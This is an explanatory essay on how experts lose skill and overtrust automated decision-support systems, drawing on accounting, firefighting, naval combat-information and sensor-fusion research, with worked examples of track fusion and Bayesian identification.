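# Skill fade and overtrust when experts rely on automated decision-support systems

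## What these systems do and the two risks they bring

A decision-support system is software that gathers information, interprets it or recommends an action while a person remains responsible for the decision. Pilots, naval officers, fire commanders and doctors use such systems, often under time pressure, and so do people in slower trades such as accounting. Using such a system brings two risks: a person may go along with it when it is wrong, and may lose the ability to do the work without it.

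An accounting firm in Northern Europe ran into the second risk. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, interviewed its staff about fixed asset management, the job of tracking how a client's buildings, machines and vehicles lose value. This is hard there because the accounting rules and the tax rules differ, and the differences accumulate over the years. In 2008 the firm adopted software for the job. The accountants entered purchase prices and chose depreciation methods, and the software calculated the rest and produced a report laid out like the tax office's form. The accountants remained legally responsible for what they filed.

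The software worked very well, and the tax office sent fewer queries. The team leader recalled "extremely solid trust" in it. The accountants stopped examining the reports before sending them, and when the tax office did send a query, one of them pasted in the software's suggested answer. After seven years the managers retired the software to simplify the firm's computer systems. Within months, clients and the tax office were asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences, which the software had always done. One accountant admitted they "kind of didn't even know" this step existed. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's maker.

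### Reliability, trust and reliance

An expert is someone who can do a task unaided after long practice. Many experts also do it fast by making recognition-primed decisions, in which they recognize a situation as typical, think of one suitable action and check it by imagining how it would work, without comparing options. Unaided performance is how well a person does the task when the system is absent or switched off. Skill fade is the loss of a skill through lack of practice.

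The basic measure of a decision-support system is its reliability, which is how often its output is correct in the conditions where people use it. The reliability found in a vendor's trials may not hold in a different hospital or sea.

Trust is the attitude that a system will perform when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person does with the system's output. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, distinguishes the two because reliance also depends on other factors, such as workload, self-confidence and available time. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore not enough to determine how people will behave.

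Overtrust is relying on a system more than its reliability warrants, and undertrust is relying on it less. Lee and See define the mismatch by a person's attitude toward the system, and call the behavior that can follow "misuse" or "disuse". Their example of misuse is the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills, who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

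Trust calibration is the match between a person's reliance on a system and the system's reliability, and it has to hold case by case as well as on average. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and a doctor accepts 90 of them at random. Her acceptance rate equals the system's accuracy, but she has still accepted about nine of the ten wrong recommendations and rejected about nine right ones. She needs a way to tell the right recommendations from the wrong ones, and that usually requires knowing the work.

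The errors that overtrust causes are called automation bias. People make errors of commission when they act on wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss something because the system did not flag it. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found automation bias in both experts and novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

By these definitions, it is not obvious that the accountants overtrusted their software. Its reports were right, and although the accountants' own checks gave them little reason to believe this, they had some reason to because the tax office had raised no problems. They lost the skill anyway, which shows that people can lose a skill just by no longer doing the work, even when the system is accurate and their trust in its output is justified.

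### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of why this happens is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. It draws mainly on process industries, where operators run a plant from a control room, with some examples from the flight deck.

She argues that a designer who thinks of the operator as unreliable will automate whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. Broadly, the operator still has to check that the automatic system is working and take over, or call someone who can, when it is not.

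Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas a novice overshoots and the process swings around its target. These skills deteriorate without use, particularly the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when. Operators who have spent years monitoring may therefore have become novices again. When they take over and see an odd reading, they cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged their last correction, and correcting their own errors adds to their workload. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

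It also requires knowledge. People recall what they know more readily when they use it often, and Bainbridge argued that working knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback on whether an action worked. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is not a substitute. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

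Monitoring is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. A deeper problem is that nobody can check the computer's decisions step by step as it makes them, because it was installed to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator can only judge whether a result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, since it is unclear why human judgement that was too weak to make the decision should be strong enough to approve it.

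She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

Several steps in Bainbridge's argument had experimental support in 1983, including the half-hour limit, which was based on vigilance studies. But the argument as a whole rested on reasoning, and she did not measure how fast or how far operators lose their skills. She also noted that the problem is smaller where alarms are frequent, because operators then get plenty of experience in controlling the process and thinking about it.

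Bainbridge's main case was a machine that acts until it fails, so her argument may not fully apply to a system that only advises. A doctor with a diagnostic aid still decides about every patient and so keeps some practice. Bainbridge thought that people who follow advice react more slowly and in a less integrated way than people who work out the sequence of actions themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking. But she also cited a study in which computer aid made performance worse because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Those operators were still getting practice, so whether advice displaces practice depends on how people use it.

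*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the earlier argument to a newer kind of software, AI agents, which are programs that take over a whole task from the user. It adds that expert users over-rely on agents especially when the task is slightly outside their expertise, such as when an experienced software developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

### How the two risks could feed each other

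Overtrust and skill fade are separate problems, but each could plausibly make the other worse. A person who relies on the system practises less, and so may become worse at both the task and noticing the system's mistakes. Because unnoticed mistakes don't lower trust, the person may then defer more and practise even less. *AI as Teammate* (2026) points out that in medical training, each act of delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, but repeated delegation erodes the skill.

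Lee and See describe a related feedback loop that involves only trust. People may monitor a highly trusted system less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. People don't use a system they distrust, so they have little chance to learn that it has improved. Small differences in initial trust can therefore lead one operator to monitor a system less and another to avoid using it.

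The loop is hard to leave because deferring to the system becomes more reasonable as the expert's skill fades. Suppose a system is right in 90 cases out of 100 and an expert working alone is right in 93. Her disagreement is then a useful sign that the system may be wrong. If relying on the system lowers her unaided accuracy to 80, deferring becomes the better policy in most cases. The team has then lost its best means of catching the system's ten errors in every 100 cases.

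Rinta-Kahila and colleagues based a loop of this kind on the accounting firm. In their model, reliance makes people complacent, so they pay less attention to the work and their skill declines. The task then feels more burdensome and the software more attractive. They added a second loop at the level of the organisation, in which good results gave the managers no reason to enforce training. The firm had appointed one accountant to keep up with the rules and teach the others, but attendance at outside courses was optional and nobody assessed what the others knew. That accountant left soon after the managers decided to retire the software.

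The accountants' case illustrates how reliance can lead to lost skill, but it is weak evidence for the full circle. It consists of 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them at one firm, and the researchers discovered the loss after it had happened, so they had no earlier measure of skill. More importantly, the study reports no software errors, so it cannot show that lost skill made the accountants miss any.

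The loop is therefore a hypothesis. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, who include misplaced trust and eroding capability in a wider model of cascading risks, concede that the strength and direction of the links in it remain largely untested. Each link needs its own test:

- Whether reliance reduces practice is a matter of observing what people do with the system running, since some will do the work anyway.
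- Whether reduced practice lowers skill takes a comparison of unaided performance before and after a period of use.
- To find out whether lower skill hides the system's errors, an experimenter can plant wrong advice and see who catches it.
- Whether missed errors increase deference can only come out by following the same people over time.

A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. The loop could also break at any point, for instance if an obvious failure leads people to do the work themselves again, or if a profession requires its members to stay in practice. The loop is probably strongest where the system is very reliable, because such failures are rare.

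### What skill fade is not

Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, distinguishes "deskilling", the loss of a skill someone already had, from "never-skilling", the failure to develop one because the system did the relevant thinking. He adds "mis-skilling", in which a person absorbs the system's errors into later reasoning. The accounting firm had some deskilling and some never-skilling. One accountant had long experience of fixed assets before the software arrived. Two others joined the department at about the time it was introduced and never acquired her depth, so part of the apparent loss was knowledge they had never had. Someone whose skill has faded needs to resume the old practice, while someone who never had it needs to be taught from the start.

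*AI as Teammate* calls deskilling the most visible of these failures because assessments that once showed competence will show the decline. Seeing it requires testing people without the system and comparing the results with earlier ones, as researchers have tried to do with doctors who perform colonoscopies. The accounting firm didn't test anyone, and nobody noticed the decline there for seven years.

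In a momentary lapse of attention, the person still has the skill but is not applying it, perhaps because other tasks compete with the monitoring. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds that complacency occurs under this condition. If the person then does the task with full attention and the system turned off, performance should recover at once, which will not happen if the skill has faded.

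A third possible cause of a poor takeover is not knowing what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An expert who has to take over without that preparation may do badly for the first few minutes, even with every skill intact. A late, clumsy takeover in an accident therefore does not by itself prove that the crew's skills had faded.

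### The order of work

Anyone who has to introduce a decision-support system, or judge whether it is safe to rely on, does best to start by learning which cues the experts use and how they reach decisions. Without that knowledge, nobody can say which skills need protecting or what information the system might hide from the experts. The next step is to find out how reliable the system's picture of the situation is, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a person relies on it too much or too little. In ships and aircraft, this picture often comes from sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate of what is there.

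Once those two things are established, it makes sense to choose whether the system should decide, advise or only inform. People can then start to use it, and their reliance on it can be measured and corrected, with care not to replace overtrust with undertrust. Tests of unaided skill come next, followed by a practice programme for any skills the tests show to be fading. The baseline test, however, has to take place before the system goes into service, because once people have worked with it for a year or two, there is no way to find out how good they were without it.

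## Finding out how experienced people decide

Experts often cannot say how they decide. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed a firefighter who said he never made decisions. When Klein asked about his last fire, the man described parking the truck, getting out the hoses and going into the house. Klein asked why he had gone in instead of working from outside. The firefighter thought it was obvious that water from outside would have pushed the fire deeper into the house. According to Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, the firefighter had taken account of the kind of fire, the structure of the house and its distance from other buildings, but had never been aware of a second option.

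This man said nothing useful when asked how he worked in general, but he gave a good deal of useful detail when asked about one fire. Most of what researchers know about recognition-primed decisions comes from interviews about specific incidents.

### What fire commanders do

The US Army paid for the study *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) to learn how people decide under extreme time pressure. The researchers interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years of experience, about 32 difficult incidents, nearly all of them fires. They broke these down into 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have done more than one thing. If an officer could think of no alternative, the interviewer asked what a novice might foolishly have tried, or suggested an alternative.

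At 127 of the 156 decision points (81%), the commander recognised the situation as typical and knew what to do. Commanders compared options at 18 points (under 12%), and at the remaining 11 they faced something unfamiliar and had to invent a response. Most decisions took less than a minute. Commanders compared options less often than the researchers had expected, even though the researchers thought their own hypothesis, that commanders would save time by comparing only two options, was radical.

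Eight of the 18 comparisons came from one fire, at an oil pumping station, which took a week to contain. The local chiefs had never seen a fire like it. They argued for two days, planned for a third, and then brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and could see at once what to do. The other ten comparisons came from more ordinary incidents, and the commander usually made the choice based on a single consideration. One commander, who had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away, chose to use a ladder instead of the remains of the staircase because it was safer.

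### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and his co-workers built a model from these accounts and later refined it. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) presents a version in which an expert who recognises a situation knows at the same time which cues matter, what to expect next, which goals are feasible and what action is typical.

One of the fires illustrates all four. A commander arrived at a four-storey apartment building, saw no smoke from the front, and found the laundry chute burning in the basement. He recognised a vertical-shaft fire that had just started, so the cue that mattered was how far up the chute it had spread. He expected his crews to get above it in time, which made putting it out a feasible goal. The typical action was to attack it from above, so he sent hoses to the first and second floors.

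The crews reported that the fire had already passed them. The commander went back to the front of the building and saw smoke coming from under the roof. He pictured how the fire must have climbed the chute to the fourth floor and pushed smoke along the hall, and he realized that the building was filling with fire. All four products of recognition changed. The front stairway, which he had ignored, became important as an escape route. He expected that the fire might spread too fast for everyone to get out. His goal became rescue, so he told the crews to stop fighting the fire and search the rooms, and he called for more help. They got all the occupants out, but the fire gutted the building.

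Because he had expected the crews to get above the fire, he learned from their report that he had misread the situation, as well as that the hoses were in the wrong place.

Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, distinguishes three variants of the process. In the simplest and probably most common, the expert recognises the situation and acts. In the second, the situation is unclear or violates an expectation, so the expert has to work out what is going on. One way is to build a story that accounts for the evidence, as the commander did when he pictured the fire's route. If there are rival stories, the expert judges which is the most consistent and plausible.

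In the third variant, the situation is clear but the action may not work. The expert checks it by mental simulation, imagining the action being carried out and looking for where it goes wrong. If he finds a flaw, he tries to repair the plan, and if he cannot, he moves on to the next most typical action. He takes the first one that seems good enough instead of looking for the best, which the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing".

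A rescue in the fireground study shows how this check works. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a road sign at a highway overpass, with two firefighters holding on to her. The commander first thought of the standard harness, which fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over to put it on, saw that this would endanger her and his crew, and rejected it. A second standard device had the same drawback, and he could not think of another way to use it that was simple enough. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. It fastens from behind with one buckle, and he ordered his crew to use it. This took less than a minute, and he never compared two options with each other.

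But he had not foreseen that a belt made to go over a firefighter's thick coat would be too big for her. She slipped through it and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. Afterwards he realised that a plain rope would have worked, but he had not thought of it because firefighters no longer saw rope as a main rescue tool. Mental simulation can help people find faults in an option, but only if they think of that option in the first place.

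### The roots in chess

The idea that experts choose by recognition came partly from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who began studying chess masters in the 1930s, found that grandmasters pick a favourite move and explore its consequences more and more deeply, instead of looking briefly at every possible move. Klein and his co-workers also saw a similarity to William Chase and Herbert Simon's 1973 work on how chess players recognise and classify positions.

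Chess also allows a test that firefighting does not, because strong players can judge a move independently of the person who chose it. Klein and three co-workers showed four difficult positions to 16 skilled players and recorded the first move each player mentioned. Panels of grandmasters had judged 20 of the 124 legal moves acceptable, so random choices would have been acceptable about 16% of the time. Of the players' 64 first moves, 41 (64%) were acceptable.

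This is good evidence for the model's central claim, that experience leads people to consider a reasonable option first. But more than a third of the first moves were poor, in a game where the player can see the whole board and nothing changes while he thinks. A fire commander or an officer watching a radar screen has neither advantage.

### Naval officers on Aegis cruisers

An Aegis cruiser is a US warship whose computers link its radars and weapons. Its officers work in a windowless room, the combat information centre, and decide from displays and spoken reports whether an approaching aircraft is a threat. They therefore resemble most people who will use a decision-support system more closely than fire commanders do.

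Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, interviewed 31 experienced crew members about real problems at sea. The interviews produced accounts of 14 incidents containing 183 decisions. Of these, 103 were judgements about what was happening and 80 were about what to do.

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that the officers made 87% of their situation assessments by matching features, which means comparing what they observed with what they had seen before. They made another 12% by building a story to explain the evidence. They chose 94% of their actions by recognising a tactic that applied. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) reports the same study, but its figures for stories and recognised actions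 are each one percentage point higher.

Matching features is hard because many features fit more than one kind of aircraft. Officers generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat, but many fly in between. A low aircraft that slows down may be aiming a weapon or may have a harmless reason for slowing. Hutchins and colleagues estimate that an officer with full information would use about twelve variables. Some of these are the aircraft's responses to the ship's actions, such as whether it answers a radio warning. Of the 80 decisions about what to do, 14 were attempts to get more information and only 20 were meant to resolve the situation.

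The 94% may partly reflect officers recognising tactics from rules they had learned, because the Navy gives them rules of engagement and planned responses for many situations. In the fireground study, by contrast, the researchers looked for rules that a complete novice could safely have applied and found none. In both studies, experts rarely compared options, but this does not show that the same skill explains both results.

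### Errors typical of recognition

The interviews recorded how people decided but little about how well they decided, a gap that the Navy's simulations partly filled. Hutchins and colleagues ran six pairs, each made up of a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, through four scenarios of about 25 minutes on a simulation of existing ship displays. Each scenario had 11 to 14 ships or aircraft that needed attention, many others in the background, and deliberately ambiguous evidence. The researchers counted an average of 14 serious errors, defined as those that might lead to deaths or significant political embarrassment, with a range from 9 to 22. The officers took only about half of the actions that their rules required.

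Some of the errors are what you would expect from people who match the current situation to past ones. Morrison and colleagues describe officers who formed a first view of whether a track (the system's running record of one detected object) was a threat and kept it for the whole scenario, whatever they learned later. Officers also judged a track by old intelligence, their assessment of a similar track, or unrelated experiences.

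Other errors were failures of memory. Officers mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as a descending one, or attributed one track's past behaviour to another. Such slips would cause trouble for any method of deciding, but they are particularly dangerous for someone who relies on recognition, because a few wrong features can make a harmless aircraft fit a familiar pattern of attack.

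Most of the 14 errors were failures to act, which Hutchins and colleagues attributed mainly to heavy workload and the limits of attention and memory, so it would be wrong to blame recognition for all of the errors. No team tried a different way of deciding, so nobody knows whether comparing options would have led to fewer errors, or to more because it takes longer.

Experts can also explain away evidence against their first view. Klein reviewed 25 decisions labelled as poor in his database. Lack of experience was by far the most common cause, followed by lack of timely information. In a third group, the decision-makers had all the information they needed but found a reason to dismiss each cue that contradicted their view. In a related error, fire commanders tend to keep fighting a fire after they should have given up the building.

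Building a story can also mislead, as a case in *Decision Making in Action* shows. An Israeli general had to judge whether an aircraft was a lost airliner. It appeared to prepare to land, then turned and fled west. He could not think why an honest pilot would do that, so he ordered his fighters to force it down. The aircraft was a Libyan airliner. Klein comments that even in hindsight it is hard to name a better strategy. That may be true, but a person's failure to think of an innocent explanation is weak evidence that there isn't one, especially when he does not know what the pilot can see.

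A decision-support system could make some of these errors less common and others more common. It can record which track was descending. But if it labels a track as hostile early on, officers then find that first assessment hard to give up.

### How far to trust the interviews

The fireground figures come from commanders' memories. Of the 32 incidents, 19 had happened within the previous year, but 11 were more than three years old. People may tidy up a story when they retell it, and they may not know how they reached a decision. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported experiments in which people were unaware of what had influenced their responses. Klein and his co-workers replied that their interviewers asked what a commander had seen, heard and thought at a given moment, and never simply why he had acted. The interviewers also pushed commanders to say they had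 compared options, but the commanders firmly denied it, which makes it less likely that they were saying what the interviewers wanted to hear.

The commanders may have compared options without being aware of it. Klein replies that nobody can prove that something isn't happening, and that the burden of proof lies with those who think it is. He adds that less than a minute is too short for a full analysis. This is a fair reply to the view that commanders list and score their options, but it is less persuasive against the idea that two or three possible actions compete quickly and without awareness.

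The researchers who proposed the model also did the coding. In the first study, they read and criticised each other's work but did not formally check whether two coders would classify a decision the same way. In later work, the coders agreed in 87% to 94% of cases, although they may have shared the same assumptions.

The share of decisions made by recognition also depended on which decisions the researchers counted. The 81% covers every decision point in a hard incident, including trivial ones. Among fire commanders' non-routine decisions, the share was 58% for experts and 46% for novices. That gap is in the direction the model predicts, but it is based on 33 and 48 decisions and could easily be chance. Klein and colleagues also report 51% for teams fighting forest fires, 60% for design engineers, who were not under time pressure, and 42% for trainee tank platoon leaders. Klein lists studies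 by other teams that support the model too. One used videotapes of flight crews dealing with emergencies in a simulator, so it did not depend on the crews' memories.

It seems safe to conclude that experts under time pressure often act without deliberately comparing options, but it is much less certain that they do so four times out of five.

The fireground study also did not test whether the recognised actions were good. The researchers were studying how commanders decided, and they found some errors of judgement. They presented the accounts as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model. The chess result gives some support for trusting intuition, but whether intuition deserves trust in a particular job depends on conditions that need checking there. An interviewer should therefore treat an expert's account as a guide to what the expert uses, and look elsewhere for evidence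 that it works.

### The critical decision method

The interview technique from the fireground study became known as the critical decision method. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, describe it as a way to uncover knowledge that manuals leave out. It is still in use. *Using the Delphi Technique and Critical Decisions Method* (2026) applied it to how people recognise sepsis, in order to write realistic training scenarios for nursing students.

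Choosing the experts takes some thought. Rank and length of service are imperfect guides, the most senior people may be too busy, and some of the best are not talkative. Klein and MacGregor suggest that one person is more expert than another if she knows the causes the other knows about and can also recognise circumstances that change how they operate. An interview takes about two hours and goes better with two interviewers and a recording. It then runs as follows:

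1. Choose a hard incident, preferably a recent one, that the expert handled personally and that called for more than standard procedure. Incidents that include mistakes are especially useful.
2. Let the expert tell the whole story without interruption. This brings out what the expert thinks important, and makes the interviewer a listener instead of an interrogator.
3. Go through it again and build a timeline of what happened, in what order and for how long, and what the expert knew at each point. Relative times matter more than clock times. Official records can settle some of the details.
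4. Stop at each point where the expert could have acted differently. Ask what he saw and heard, how he got the information and how sure of it he was, what he expected to happen next, what he was trying to achieve, and whether he considered anything else.
5. Ask what a less experienced person would have missed or done instead, and at what stage in his own career the expert would have got it wrong.

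In one of the fireground interviews, a captain described leading his crew into a house and spraying water on flames at the back, with little effect. He ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement beneath them. The captain put his decision down to a "sixth sense", but in answering these questions he recalled that the room had been unusually hot and quiet and had not cooled when he sprayed the flames. In his experience, a fire that hot would be noisy, and water would cool the room. He had noticed the heat and the quiet partly because he usually left the ear flaps of his mask open.

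The question about novices matters because textbooks may omit the cues that experts use. Miletello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, studied how nurses in neonatal intensive care spot the early signs of NEC, a dangerous bowel disease. Each sign is a small change likely to appear at some point in any baby's stay. Expert nurses follow the signs over time and notice when several occur together, but the teaching literature did little to help new nurses learn this. A designer who worked from that literature would probably leave this pattern out of the system.

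### From interviews to a list of cues

The interviews take a long time to analyse, with each incident in the fireground study taking between three and seven hours to code. For a new system, the most important result is a list of cues, each with its meaning and, where possible, how fast it should change. For example, a commander at a plastics factory told the researchers that if the hoses are reaching the seat of the fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. This is more useful than "Check that the water is reaching the fire", which is too vague to design for.

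Each cue can then become a requirement for a new system, as the right-hand column below shows. The first three cues come from the fireground interviews and the last two from the naval work.

| Cue | What it suggests to the expert | What the system must preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke turns whitish soon after spraying starts | Water is reaching the seat of the fire | The colour of the smoke and the speed of the change |
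| The roof feels spongy underfoot | Fire is burning below and the roof may give way | A direct line to someone who knows how a sound roof feels |
| A room stays hot and quiet despite the water | The main fire is somewhere else | Heat and sound from inside the room |
| An aircraft has been losing height | It may be preparing to attack | The track's recent history as well as its present height |
| An aircraft ignores a radio warning | It may be hostile, or may be unable to hear | Which warnings the ship sent and what the aircraft did next |

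A system can remove a cue without anyone intending it. A mask that sealed the captain's ears would have protected him better from the heat, but he might then have missed the warning. The ship displays of the 1990s gave an aircraft's height as a number. To notice a descent, an officer following several aircraft had to remember that one had been at 14,000 feet a minute earlier and subtract the 10,000 now on the screen. The officer needed to see the change in height, which the display didn't show directly. A prototype display that the Navy built later drew the change as a line.

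Some evidence suggests that designing from such lists improves performance. Klein reports that he and his co-workers used the decisions and cues they had identified to redesign the screens of weapons directors, who guide fighters from a radar aircraft. After four and a half hours of practice, the directors performed about 20% better on the new screens than on the old ones, which they had used for more than 1,000 hours. Klein is reporting on his own design, though, and the result does not show how much of the improvement came from the interviews and how much from ordinary good design.

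A list made from interviews will also have gaps. The captain never named the mismatch between heat, noise and water as his reason for leaving. The researchers inferred it, and they may have missed other cues or included some that experts mention but do not use. Researchers can check a cue in a simulator by removing it, leaving the rest, and seeing whether experts decide worse or more slowly. If they do, the new system has to keep that cue, even if no expert asked for it.

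## How sensor data become a single picture

One symbol on a warship's screen may stand for an aircraft that two radars, a radio receiver and another ship have all reported. Sensor fusion combines those reports into that symbol, and many of the cues that experts use are lost in the process unless the designer keeps them.

Designers accept this loss because sensors have different weaknesses. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car with a radar and a camera. The radar measures distance well but is less exact about sideways position, and the camera does the reverse. Together they locate an object in both directions. When two sensors measure the same thing, the system can also detect that one of them has gone wrong.

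### Matching the reports

The system first has to put all the reports on the same map and clock. Garner and Assenmacher listed these requirements for US Navy aircraft in the *Proceedings for The Second Annual Symposium and Exhibition on Situational Awareness* (1997) and added that each source needs a confidence level based on its record.

Small alignment errors have large effects at long range. If a radar's north is one degree off, an aircraft 100 km away appears about 1.7 km to one side of its true position. Sensors need to be realigned repeatedly because temperature, wear and software updates all shift their alignment.

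Timing errors matter more the faster things move, because the error from poor synchronisation depends on both the size of the timing error and the motion of the vehicle (Jellum, Bryne and colleagues, 2022, *The Syncline Model*). Gammelli and colleagues describe a radar measurement that reaches the computer 30 milliseconds after the radar made it. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second covers 7.5 metres in that time, which hardly matters. In ten seconds it covers 2.5 km. The system should therefore apply each report to the time it was measured, not the time it arrived.

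Next the system matches reports that belong to the same object. It predicts where each existing track should be by now and measures how far the new report is from each prediction, relative to the uncertainty. A gap of 4 km is large for sensors accurate to 100 metres but small for sensors accurate to 5 km. The system assigns the report to the nearest track if it is within a set limit, called a gate. Otherwise it leaves the report unmatched and may start a new track.

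### Combining positions

Suppose two radars measure the distance to one aircraft at the same moment. The first reads 100 km with a standard deviation of 2 km, so about two-thirds of its readings fall within 2 km of the true distance. The second reads 104 km with a standard deviation of 1 km. The system weights each reading by the inverse of its variance (the standard deviation squared), so the weights are 1/2² = 0.25 and 1/1² = 1.

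Estimate = (0.25 × 100 + 1 × 104) / (0.25 + 1) = 103.2 km

Standard deviation = √(1 / (0.25 + 1)) = 0.89 km

The combined estimate from two radars lies closer to the more precise reading, and its stated error is smaller than either radar's. This holds only if the radars' errors are independent.

The second line does not include the readings, so if the second radar had read 110 km, the estimate would have been 108 km and the standard deviation would still have been 0.89 km. But when radars this precise give readings 10 km apart, it almost certainly means that one is faulty or that they are tracking different aircraft.

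The system therefore needs a separate check on whether the readings agree. The difference between them should have a standard deviation of √(2² + 1²) = 2.24 km. A difference of 4 km is 1.8 times that, which is unremarkable. A difference of 10 km is 4.5 times that, and the system should reject one of the readings or raise an alarm. Gammelli and colleagues recommend running such a check on every incoming report and giving less weight to a sensor that keeps failing it. In their example, rain spoils a camera's measurements, so the system relies more on radar until the weather clears.

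A Kalman filter, the standard method for following a moving object, applies the same weighting over time. It moves the track forward at the last estimated speed, treats this prediction as one more reading, and combines it with the next report. If reports keep placing the aircraft closer than predicted, the filter raises its estimate of how fast the aircraft is approaching.

The uncertainty in the aircraft's position grows between reports. If its speed is uncertain by 50 metres per second, a minute without reports adds an error of about 3 km, and the standard deviation of the position should rise from 0.89 km to about 3.1 km.

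### Inferring identity

To estimate how likely an aircraft is to be hostile, the system needs a starting probability, called the prior. Suppose the prior is 10% because 10% of the aircraft in the area are hostile, and that 80% of hostile aircraft ignore a radio warning, compared with 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 aircraft, 80 of the 100 hostile ones will ignore the warning, and so will 180 of the 900 others. An aircraft that ignores the warning therefore has an 80 in 260 chance of being hostile, or about 31%.

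This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to apply using odds. The prior odds are 1 to 9. The ignored warning multiplies them by four, giving 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. Suppose a receiver then picks up a radar signal that is also four times likelier to come from a hostile aircraft. If this evidence is independent of the first, the odds become 16 to 9, or 64%. But if the second report is only another ship relaying the ignored warning, it adds no new evidence, and the probability should stay at 31%.

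Many real cases fall in between. A pilot with a broken radio will miss the second warning as well as the first, so two unanswered warnings should count for less than two independent signs. The right answer is then between 31% and 64%, depending on how common broken radios are.

The prior also has a large effect. If only 1% of the aircraft in the area are hostile, even two independent reports that an aircraft is hostile raise the probability to just 14%. An officer who sees only the final figure cannot tell which prior the designer chose, or whether it suits the ship's current location.

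In the last step, the system reduces the probability to a label on a symbol. *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003), from the US military's SIAP System Engineering Task Force, gives an example set of seven labels: pending, unknown, assumed friend, friend, neutral, suspect and hostile. If a system changes an aircraft's label to "suspect" when the probability reaches 50%, one relayed report that it wrongly counts as new is enough to change the label. A crew that acts on a wrong identity may fire on its own side, as the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg did in 2024 when they shot down a US Navy fighter.

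### How the picture goes wrong

Each step can fail, often without making the picture look any worse.

Wrong association can merge two objects or split one. If two aircraft fly closer together than the sensors can separate, their reports may all go to one track, which may then combine one aircraft's climb with the other's turn. If the offset between misaligned radars is bigger than the gate, one aircraft gets two tracks, which the task force calls "ambiguous". It calls a track with no object behind it "spurious".

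Tracks can also swap when two aircraft cross or fly close together. Each new report then fits either track about equally well, and the system may continue each track with the other aircraft's reports. The system attaches identity to the track number, so an airliner can end up with a bomber's label while both symbols keep moving smoothly on the display. The naval officers in the earlier simulations confused tracks because they misremembered the numbers, but a swap would mislead even an officer who remembered them correctly.

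Double counting makes the system understate its uncertainty. If it counts the 104 km reading twice, the estimate moves only to 103.6 km, but the stated standard deviation falls from 0.89 km to 0.67 km. The true standard deviation is now 0.92 km, so the estimate is slightly less precise than before, although it appears more precise. *State Estimation* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which a system fuses an estimate with itself and the stated variance halves. If two stations keep exchanging estimates and treat each one as new information, the uncertainty they state will keep shrinking even though no sensor has taken another reading.

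Exact copies are easy to catch, but overlap is often hidden. Gammelli and colleagues mention sensors mounted on the same vehicle, estimates that rely on the same map, and one data stream that already includes another. One remedy is for stations to send only new measurements. When the amount of overlap is unknown, a method called covariance intersection can combine two estimates without assuming they are independent. For the two radars, this means keeping the more precise reading, 104 km with a standard deviation of 1 km. If the readings were in fact independent, the system loses a little precision, which seems acceptable.

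Old data can look current because the filter keeps moving a track along its predicted course after reports stop, even though the real aircraft may have turned. Data about fixed objects can also go out of date. On 28 February 2026, a US missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a preliminary US assessment that intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people for the strike, so it is an example of stale data rather than AI error.

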